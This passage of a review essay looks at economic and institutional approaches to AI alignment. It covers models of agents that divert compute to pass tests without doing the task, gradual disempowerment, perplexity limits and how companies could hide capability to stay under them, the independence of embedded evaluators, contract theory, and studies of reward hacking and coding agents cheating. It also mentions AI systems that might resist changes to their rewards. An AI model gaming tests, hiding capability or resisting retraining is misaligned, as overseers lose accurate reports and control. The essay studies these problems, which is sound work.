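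In the model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some for useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the intended problem. It values both the firm's expected profit and its score on the unauthorised task, but each extra unit of capacity it diverts adds less to that score than the one before. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

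Two forces act on the agent. Pinter calls the first "price discipline." When agents at many software firms divert capacity from useful work, human engineers have less AI work to build on, so firms want fewer engineers and wages fall. With useful AI work scarce and engineers cheaper, an extra unit of that work becomes more profitable. Since the agent puts some value on profit, it has more reason to return to useful work.

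The second force comes from a shared risk. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely it is that a common event, such as a failure that spreads between firms, will destroy part of everyone's output. The event reduces profits but not the agent's score. As the event becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agent compared with diversion, so the agent diverts more, which raises the risk again. If the event reduced the score and profits by the same proportion, this feedback would disappear.

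In one of Pinter's examples, the event destroys 99 per cent of output, and three outcomes are possible with the same technology and agents. The table gives the values his equations imply for each.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Share of profit that firms expect to keep | Profit from an extra unit of useful work | The same, allowing for the common loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
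| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 1.05 | 0.02 |

The fourth column shows the effect of price discipline. One more unit of useful work is about five times as profitable in the last row as in the first, because so little useful work remains. The final column shows that the shared risk outweighs this effect. In each row, the final figure equals the score the agent would gain from one more unit of diversion, so the agent has no reason to change what it does.

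Which outcome occurs depends on how much diversion agents expect from each other. If they expect little, profits look safe, useful work is worth doing, and diversion stays low. If they expect a lot, profits look almost worthless and they divert most of their capacity, which makes the expectation correct. The middle outcome is a tipping point. When Pinter lets agents repeatedly update their expectations, small departures from it grow, whereas those from the other two die away.

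Small changes in the agent's aims can also have large effects. If the agent in this example put 30 per cent less weight on its score, it would divert nothing, even though its objective would still be faulty. This supports Hanson, since it shows that a market can make a misaligned agent behave well. But if the agent put 20 per cent more weight on its score, only the outcome with the most diversion would remain.

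Markets also don't necessarily produce the right amount of AI, because a firm that buys more capacity ignores the extra risk this creates for everyone else. In Pinter's model with a single industry, a small coordinated cut in capacity usually makes people better off when agents are diverting some of it. Moving some spending from capacity to checking the agents' work also makes people better off in this model. With two industries, the effect of adding capacity can depend on which industry expands. In his numerical example, a small charge on AI capacity helps in one industry and does harm in the other.

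Hanson's list of difficulties included coordination between agents, and Pinter examines a case in which one controller directs the agents at many firms. The controller has more reason to divert capacity, because the resulting fall in wages partly offsets the lost profit. It also has more reason to avoid the shared risk, which threatens all the firms it serves. Either effect can be larger, so coordination does not always make things worse.

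Price discipline works only because the agent values profit. Pinter suggests that the agent might value profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing power. But if Kolt is right that AI agents need not care about money, some will not respond to prices. Every disaster in the model is also temporary. In a version that runs over many periods, a loss of 20 per cent of income cuts AI capacity in the next period by 20 per cent. Diversion falls, the chance of another loss drops from 4.88 to 2.97 per cent, and the economy then rebuilds. The model does not include a failure from which people cannot recover, which is how Christiano's scenario ends.

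### What the parameter exercise shows

Pinter also tried to find out which outcome is realistic by asking four AI models from different companies to act as outside assessors of 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. Each model gave three assessments, estimating how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 per cent, and how much income would survive that loss.

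All twelve central assessments led to a single outcome with little diversion, from 1.0 to 6.6 per cent of capacity. The yearly chance of a common loss ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. The shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, so the feedback that produces the worst outcome in the earlier example had little effect.

If the AI models' estimates are roughly right, the exercise shows that the shared risk adds very little to the problem. It does not show that AI agents actually divert little capacity. As Pinter acknowledges, low diversion was largely an input, because the AI models supplied it. He held the agents' capability and the firms' controls fixed, so the results do not show how either will change. He also had to choose some important parameters himself, and could not verify exactly which versions of the AI models had answered.

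Some estimates were much worse. The assessors also described 36 scenarios, two of which implied chances of about 68 and 83 per cent that there would be a common loss. Pinter could produce three possible outcomes again by combining values within one assessor's ranges, although no assessor had proposed that combination and nobody knows how likely it is. He suggests next measuring how much capacity real agents divert and how they respond to rewards and prices. That would test Hanson's optimism better than more opinions from AI models.

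### How much of the advice to wait survives

Hanson thought someone should always be doing a little research, because otherwise nobody could tell when it was worth doing more. He advised waiting to do more because so little was known in 2019 about powerful AI agents. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026). Researchers have already begun to study what went wrong, so the details Hanson wanted to wait for are now available for agents of this kind.

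His warning still partly applies to rules about systems that do not exist yet. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers defined these incidents for finished AI systems and did not adapt the definition when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last could plausibly apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers might have written a better definition if they had waited, but without any reporting rule, regulators would be even less likely to learn about the next attack.

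*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a compromise in which governments avoid overregulation in the short term while building up their capacity to act. The same approach makes sense for research. Detailed contracts or laws for superintelligent agents can probably wait, because they depend on facts nobody has yet. Better records of what agents do, ways to check their work and measurements of how they respond to incentives are useful for the agents companies already use, and would also supply the evidence Hanson said was missing.

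## The case that institutions are part of the AI danger

The fourth position rejects the choice between institutions and AI. An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm everyone else. If researchers solved the technical problem, companies and governments would have very capable systems that obey them, and the result would depend on what those companies and governments wanted and on who could stop them.

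This argument requires that institutions are likely to use obedient AI badly, and that someone can improve them in time. It does not require companies to resemble machines or to be good test-beds for AI. Even if Eckersley's analogy between market failures and AI failures were wrong in every detail, it would still matter who builds advanced AI and what they gain from it. The argument also favours a narrower kind of institutional work than the first position does. Rules for AI companies and for governments that use AI matter most, far more than better hospital payments.

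### Whose goals the system serves

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of what economists call externalities, which are effects on outsiders, such as when one factory pollutes the water another uses.

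Two examples show the difference. Ted builds a system to screen job applications and removes race from the data to avoid racial bias. The system infers race from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased decisions anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network and gives it the goal of keeping users engaged. He finds out that it is making politics much more polarised but doesn't change it.

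Mark's system did what he asked. Better methods for making AI follow its operator's intentions would help Ted but would only make Mark's system better at engaging users. Researchers faced the same obstacle in the experiments on X's feed. They found a ranking that reduced hostility but had no way to make the platform's owner adopt it.

Korinek and Balwit measure social alignment against an ideal from welfare economics, a formula that combines everyone's well-being into a single ranking of outcomes. They accept that nobody can achieve this ideal in practice. A society can instead produce a partial ranking, which puts some outcomes above others and leaves the rest undecided. For example, most people would agree that a bank's AI system should not defraud its customers, without agreeing on how much interest it should charge. Society then has to impose this ranking on operators through laws, social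 norms, markets and the design of the technology.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Mark is at least a person whom a court or an angry public could hold responsible. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that requires neither a careless owner nor a disobedient machine. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxes, and they need soldiers and officials who are willing to carry out orders. People can strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate, and those who run institutions know it. The danger develops in stages:

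1. AI systems do more and more work at lower cost, and companies that keep employing people lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers.
3. Governments that no longer depend on people's labour, taxes or consent have less reason to educate them, keep them healthy or listen to them.
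4. The organisations that have gained wealth use it to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

Made-up figures can illustrate the third stage. Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, of which workers pay 80. If a tenth of the workers leave the country, it loses 8 per cent of its revenue. AI later raises revenue to 300, of which workers pay only 15. If a tenth of them leave now, the government loses 1.5, or 0.5 per cent. It can afford to treat people better than before but has less need to do so.

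Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue. Norway is the usual counterexample, because it was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place first. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work, so they have kept much of the leverage that people could lose to AI.

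Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become an existential catastrophe without any sudden leap in AI's abilities. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who lose their jobs to AI will still have votes for some time and might use them to tax or restrict it. Companies also need customers with money to spend. The loss of influence is easiest to stop at the start, while people still have leverage, but at that stage it may look like ordinary economic growth.

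### Aligning AI and institutions together

Edelman and colleagues call their proposal full-stack alignment because it covers every level from the individual AI system to the market around it. They argue that a user's wish for connection turns into a revenue target as it passes up through those levels. They propose a better way to represent what people value, so that less of it gets lost.

They criticise two existing methods. The first is to infer people's preferences from their choices. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure, and compulsive scrolling counts as evidence that a person wants to scroll. The second is to write values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do in the principles they give their models. Such text can be so vague that people fill it with political slogans, and an AI moderator that follows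 it may ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

In place of these, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why a person holds a value and how it relates to others. A thick model should separate lasting values from cravings and fads, represent a group's shared norms, and apply the reasons behind a value to new situations. If a user asks about health, an assistant might work out that the user wants vitality and joy, not simply the longest possible life. The proposal covers five areas: AI systems that look after a user's values, agents that understand social norms, tools for negotiation, markets that reward what people find meaningful, and democratic regulation that can keep up with technology.

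The paper lists kidney exchange and school choice as examples of the preference-based approach. Both worked well, which suggests that preferences are good enough when the choice is narrow and people have thought about it. The approach does worse with a social media feed, where a company can shape the preferences it measures.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and few implementations exist. A more basic problem is that many institutions fail for reasons other than a lack of information. Mark, for example, knew about the polarisation. A richer description of what users value would help a platform that wanted to serve them, but it would not give a reluctant platform a reason to do so. The plan for markets that reward meaning addresses this problem directly, so the whole proposal depends heavily on whether such markets can work and who would adopt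 them.

### The reply from Marx's mistake

Goldstein and Salib count Kulveit and colleagues among the writers who underestimate markets and democracy. They compare these writers to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial society, including downward pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth and power. Marx extrapolated from these dangers and predicted a crisis. But wages are now far higher than in his time, and more people share political power.

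In Goldstein and Salib's account, property rights and freedom of contract produced growth, and democratic governments built welfare states for people whom growth would have left behind. Nobody could have foreseen the details, such as ultrasound technicians being among the successors of coal miners. Early leads did not last. Standard Oil once dominated its industry, but the American government broke it up, and it doesn't dominate the world market today. Liberal societies also have remedies for externalities, such as laws that let people sue those who harm them.

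They write that institutions may need radical changes to deal with AI, and that elections could break down if AI systems could vote and anyone could easily make more of them. They agree with Kulveit and colleagues that markets and democracy must adapt, but disagree about whether this is possible.

The comparison with Marx is weakest on the point that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise. Nineteenth-century factory owners needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy partly on the grounds that it makes a promise to share wealth credible, and so makes revolution less likely. They think the case for democracy largely holds up under AI, but this argument is weaker if a government with AI soldiers need not fear revolution.

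On the other hand, people do not lose their political rights as soon as they stop being useful. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly don't work, yet they vote and governments take care not to offend them. That is partly because workers expect to be pensioners one day, whereas nobody who controls an AI company expects to become an unemployed clerk. Past recoveries are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but they are weaker evidence about a society in which most people have nothing to withhold.

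### Whether repair can come in time

The corrections that Goldstein and Salib describe took generations. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes quickly. Gujarat's audit reform took six years to reach the whole state, even though it had succeeded in a trial. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its earlier rate in the last year. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true rate could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one. At any of these rates, a reform that takes six years would arrive after several generations of models.

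Another objection is that better institutions do not help if nobody can align AI systems. Proposals to hold operators responsible have the same weakness. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that developers can make advanced AI obey, and a 0.5 chance that institutions would then use it well. If a good outcome needs both, and the two are independent, its chance is 0.25. Better institutions that raise the second chance to 0.7 add 0.10. But if the first chance is only 0.1, the same improvement adds just 0.02. Direct work on alignment likewise adds little if institutions are sure to misuse the AI they control.

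The objection is right that institutional work cannot replace direct work, but it overlooks that institutions might also raise the first chance, by slowing companies down until researchers know how to control the AI those companies build. In late 2026 the leading AI companies were discussing how to slow down.

### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies use a common measure, called perplexity, to help decide when to hold back. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mostly from training models to predict text better. Perplexity measures how well they do it. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

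perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning.

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then asked other companies to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each further step. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although he knew they would help competitors. Less than two weeks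 later, Kaplan published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), so rivals can evidently share some valuable information without a regulator forcing them to.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless thinks that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete scheme for pacing AI would need to make up for them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could stay within the limit by making a model look worse at prediction than it is. In an extreme example, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so the first such token it encounters makes its perplexity infinite.

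Auditors would notice that, but a company could be subtler. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8 and the limit is 8.5. The company alters the model so that it gives a probability of one in a million to the correct token in one case out of a hundred, chosen where mistakes hardly matter. Then

ln(perplexity) = 0.99 × ln 8 + 0.01 × ln 1,000,000 ≈ 2.20,

and the perplexity rises to 9. The model now passes, though it is almost as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Some cases would remain unclear. A company might have a good reason to divide text into different tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could affect the score.

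Even an honest company could make its models much more capable without improving their perplexity. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since late 2025, so a limit would have more effect now.

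Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a limit might slow progress. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Much of that effort would go into reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems, so the limit might encourage the kind of training that produces reward hacking.

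Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on such methods too, but they still support the proposal because a flawed standard would gain some time and companies could improve it as its faults appeared. That seems reasonable as long as someone other than the companies decides whether they have complied, but Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would decide.

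### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies are the obvious candidates for checking those companies. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model only when it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see how a company monitors its own systems, and they can't learn that by testing a finished model.

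In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

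Two days later more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on what they find. According to Bot Mutiny, METR accepted no money from Anthropic for its assessment that autumn, only free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

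A ban on payments that depend on the findings would not remove the conflict of interest. A company that chooses its own evaluator can pay a flat fee and still hire a more lenient evaluator next time, as Gujarat's factories could before the trial assigned auditors at random. Even unpaid evaluators risk losing access to the next model if the company dislikes their report. Pooled funding would stop evaluators from relying on the company for their fee, but the company could still choose its evaluator and refuse access.

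Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult while so few organisations can do the work. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. The companies also compete for the same experts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four assessors. One of them, Goodfire, which OpenAI had reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, but thinks the one with Goodfire looks like contract work and the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

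Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from what METR published, though METR could disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, especially for anyone who wants AI to progress more slowly, but the removals leave readers unable to check the conclusions.

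The arrangement did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has more detailed terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms give a company less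 room to hide bad news than a simple right to edit would, but they fall short of the full editorial control that the open letter demanded.

Pollution audits offer only part of the solution. Inspectors can repeat a reading at a factory without revealing trade secrets, but at an AI company, the evidence that outsiders most need to check may also be the most valuable to competitors. A second body, such as a government institute, could see the complete evidence and report whether the withheld parts would change the conclusions. It would need its own funding and a legal right of access, since a company that could withdraw its cooperation could put the same pressure on the second body as on the first.

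## How far theories of pay and contracts explain AI training

Institutional work could help with advanced AI by producing knowledge about people that also holds for trained models. The closest parallel is an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this case to explain why so many employees earn a flat wage when their employers could measure part of the work and pay for that part.

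### When a small bonus is worse than none

Suppose an agent has ten hours for two tasks, and the value he produces is the hours on one multiplied by the hours on the other. An even split yields 5 × 5 = 25. The principal can measure only the first task. If she pays a flat wage, the agent gains nothing by favouring either task, so he may as well follow her instruction to divide his time evenly. If she adds a bonus for the first task, however small, he earns the most by spending all ten hours on it, and the value falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

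It is therefore best to pay no bonus in this case. This holds only if the unmeasured task is essential and the agent will work the ten hours without one. Holmström and Milgrom justify the second assumption by supposing that people like working up to a point and need incentives only to work beyond it.

The value falls to zero because the agent does not care what he produces. Suppose instead that he cares about the value a tenth as much as he cares about his pay. With a bonus of *b* for each hour on the first task, he spends 5 + 5*b* hours there, and the value is 25(1 − *b*²). A bonus of 0.2 lowers the value from 25 to 24, a bonus of 0.5 lowers it to about 19, and a bonus of 1 lowers it to zero. So weak incentives can work better than strong ones even when the agent has some interest in the result.

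In less extreme cases, some bonus is worth paying. If the principal can measure the first task exactly, Holmström and Milgrom's formula becomes

best bonus = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and *d* is the time that each extra hour on the measured task takes away from the unmeasured one. If an hour of test practice is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of creative teaching worth 16 an hour, the bonus should be 10 − 8 = 2. If practice made creative teaching easier, *d* would be negative and the bonus should be more than 10.

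Fast-food chains fit this pattern. A franchisee, who owns the restaurant, keeps at least 90 per cent of its sales, while the manager of a similar restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no explicit incentive pay. The franchisee also bears any loss in the restaurant's long-term value, so strong sales incentives are less likely to make him neglect that value.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly but can hardly measure whether it makes room for other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall. This only works if the car already has some tendency to make room, like the worker who puts in ten hours without a bonus. A language model can get such tendencies from the human writing it learns from before it is trained with rewards.

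### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue more broadly that a reward function is an incomplete contract. In their view, rewards normally fail to capture what their designers want, and this need not mean the engineering was careless. Designers leave gaps for much the same reasons as people who draft contracts, except that designers are limited by what training can use rather than by what a court can establish. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

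The comparison is weaker when the terms change. A worker has to agree to a new contract and can ask for something in return, whereas a developer can change the reward and retrain the model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this advantage could disappear if AI systems became able to resist changes to their rewards. Developers might then have to "buy out" a system, and would need to plan for this when designing its first reward.

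Contract theory's remedy of selling the project to the agent applies only partly to AI training. For a system that labels photographs on a social network, the nearest equivalent Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest is to add rewards for things like the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. But an agent who buys a project receives its actual profit, whatever produced it, while the labelling system would still be rewarded on proxies, only more of them.

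Their most important point is that law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts, which is why the worker walks around the vase. A general rule, such as disturbing as little as possible, could not replace them. The worker should probably knock the vase over if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, but perhaps not if the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

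An AI system would therefore have to predict what a community would condemn, and its training would have to make that prediction affect what it does. Current models seem better at predicting condemnation than at acting on the prediction, as the simulated attacks by Mythos 5 suggest.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The agent in the multitask model has ten hours to spend, while *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a machine that can keep working. In the paper's model, a person values several features of the world and would always like more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. She gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

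They prove that, for any level of welfare, however low, the robot eventually leaves her at or below it if three conditions hold:

1. The proxy omits at least one feature and never changes.
2. Pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or bad for her.
3. An omitted feature can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

The second condition usually holds when each extra unit of a feature adds less value, or requires giving up more of the other features, than the one before. It would fail if a company could always trade a unit of users' well-being for equally valuable revenue.

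Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, starting from a feed with high variety and well-being.

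| Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises at first, as in the curve that Gao and colleagues observed, but ends below where it started. The loss is small because variety and well-being cannot fall below zero here. It would be unlimited only if one of them could keep falling and each fall added a little more revenue.

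Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is for the system to leave every omitted feature exactly as it was, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. But in the first row of the table, all the available attention is already in use, so a system that had to keep variety and well-being at 7 could not improve anything. The second remedy is for the designer to keep revising the proxy. In the example, she would stop the system at the second row, where the true value is highest.

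Revising the proxy objective is guaranteed to help only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, and lets her change the proxy. She also has to know which features currently add the most value for the resources they use. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

A proxy can also fail when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a proxy can fail because it slightly rewards a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 100 but uses up the next 50 days, which averages 2 a day. If the proxy also gives 5 a day for holding the money needed to reach the goal, the agent does best under the proxy to hold the money forever and never reach the goal.

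These proofs, like the theorem by Marklund and colleagues, concern an agent that optimises without limit, so only experiments can show how much of the damage occurs in practice.

### What happens in training

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the comparison with economics directly. They treated a language model in training as a firm and the model that scores its answers as the firm's regulator. They trained small models from two families, Qwen and Llama, against a scorer from one family or the other, with three runs for each of the four pairings. Two larger scoring models, which were not used in this training, stood in for true quality.

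"Rent" here means the part of a score that true quality does not support. This definition is looser than that of agency rent, which subtracts the cost of doing the task. Over 600 steps of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the improvement in score was rent. In one run, the share rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at the end, and true quality stopped improving after step 370.

But quality hardly fell after its peak. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute this to the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The result resembles the effect of a moderate bonus on an agent who has some interest in what he produces, and is much milder than the unlimited loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

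Neither scorer could check facts, so accuracy was the unmeasured task. The Qwen scorer gave higher scores to confident detail, while the Llama scorer gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers asked the models 300 ordinary factual questions and about 300 about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things.

| Model | Scorer | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
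|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The last row most closely resembles the agent who puts all ten hours into the measured task. Under the Llama scorer, the Llama model almost stopped answering factual questions, which largely explains why it also invented far fewer details.

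The scorers also failed to notice when a model agreed with a user's mistake, but this behaviour did not become more common because agreeing earned about the same score as disagreeing. Training spreads faults that scorers reward, but a fault they only overlook can persist without becoming more common.

These models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and "true quality" meant the opinion of two other models. Tests of larger models show no simple pattern. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0 for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats this comparison as suggestive evidence about the effect of such training, but warns against combining rates from different studies.

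*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it would cheat in another. In *EvilGenie* (2025), coding agents cheated far more on ambiguous problems, as one would expect if gaps in the instructions cause cheating, but the study included only nine such problems.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models on twenty tasks, three times each, and recorded possible cheating on eighteen of them. More models tended to try cheating on the harder tasks. The paper concludes that recent Claude models have overcome the cheating that users reported in earlier ones. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in peralice's quick experiment, which again suggests that a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on the next.

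Models that face the same tasks and scoring rules can behave very differently, and a theory of pay does not explain why. A bonus affects an employee because she knows about it and wants the money, whereas a reward changes an AI model's weights during training, and the resulting habits can persist even when they no longer earn a reward.

### Rewards that exaggerate

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other then responds as well as possible. Paying an agent is such a game, since the principal sets the terms and the agent then decides what to do. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats whoever provides the scores as the leader and the language model as the follower. The leader knows that the model will stay close to its earlier behavior, so the most useful scores may differ from the leader's true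 judgments of the model's outputs.

In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral answer 10 per cent of the time. The slanted answer is worth 1 to the user and the neutral one is worth 2. With the usual penalty for changing its behaviour, the model ends up multiplying each answer's old probability by e raised to the power of its score, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Honest scores of 1 and 2 give

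0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.45 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74.

The neutral answer's share is then only 23 per cent, and the user's average value is 1.23. Scores of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69 per cent and the value to 1.69.

Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that, when scores must lie between 0 and a maximum, the best rule gives the maximum to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every one below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with, which is 1.69 in the example. The maximum limits how far the model can move from its old behaviour. For practical use, they replace the jump at the threshold with a smooth curve.

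They tested the method by using the scores to steer models of about 8 billion parameters as they wrote, without changing their weights. Average scores rose by 0.10 to 0.32 points in all six comparisons with ordinary steering. The largest gain was from 2.97 to 3.29. They left out two further comparisons because ordinary steering had not helped there. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated the new answers better than the ordinary ones or tied with them about 67 per cent of the time. They have not yet tested the method in training.

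Their advice is nearly the opposite of Holmström and Milgrom's. Exaggerating a score helps when the score is right and the model is slow to change, but it makes things worse when the score is wrong. Suppose the neutral answer contains an error that the scorer misses, so it is worth only 0.5. The user's average value would be 0.95 with no steering, 0.88 with the original scores and 0.65 with the exaggerated ones. A developer has to know how good the scorer is to choose between the two kinds of advice, and neither theory provides that information.

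### An older transfer

At least one idea from the study of people is already part of AI training. When judges compare pairs of answers, developers need a way to turn their choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that a judge prefers the first is

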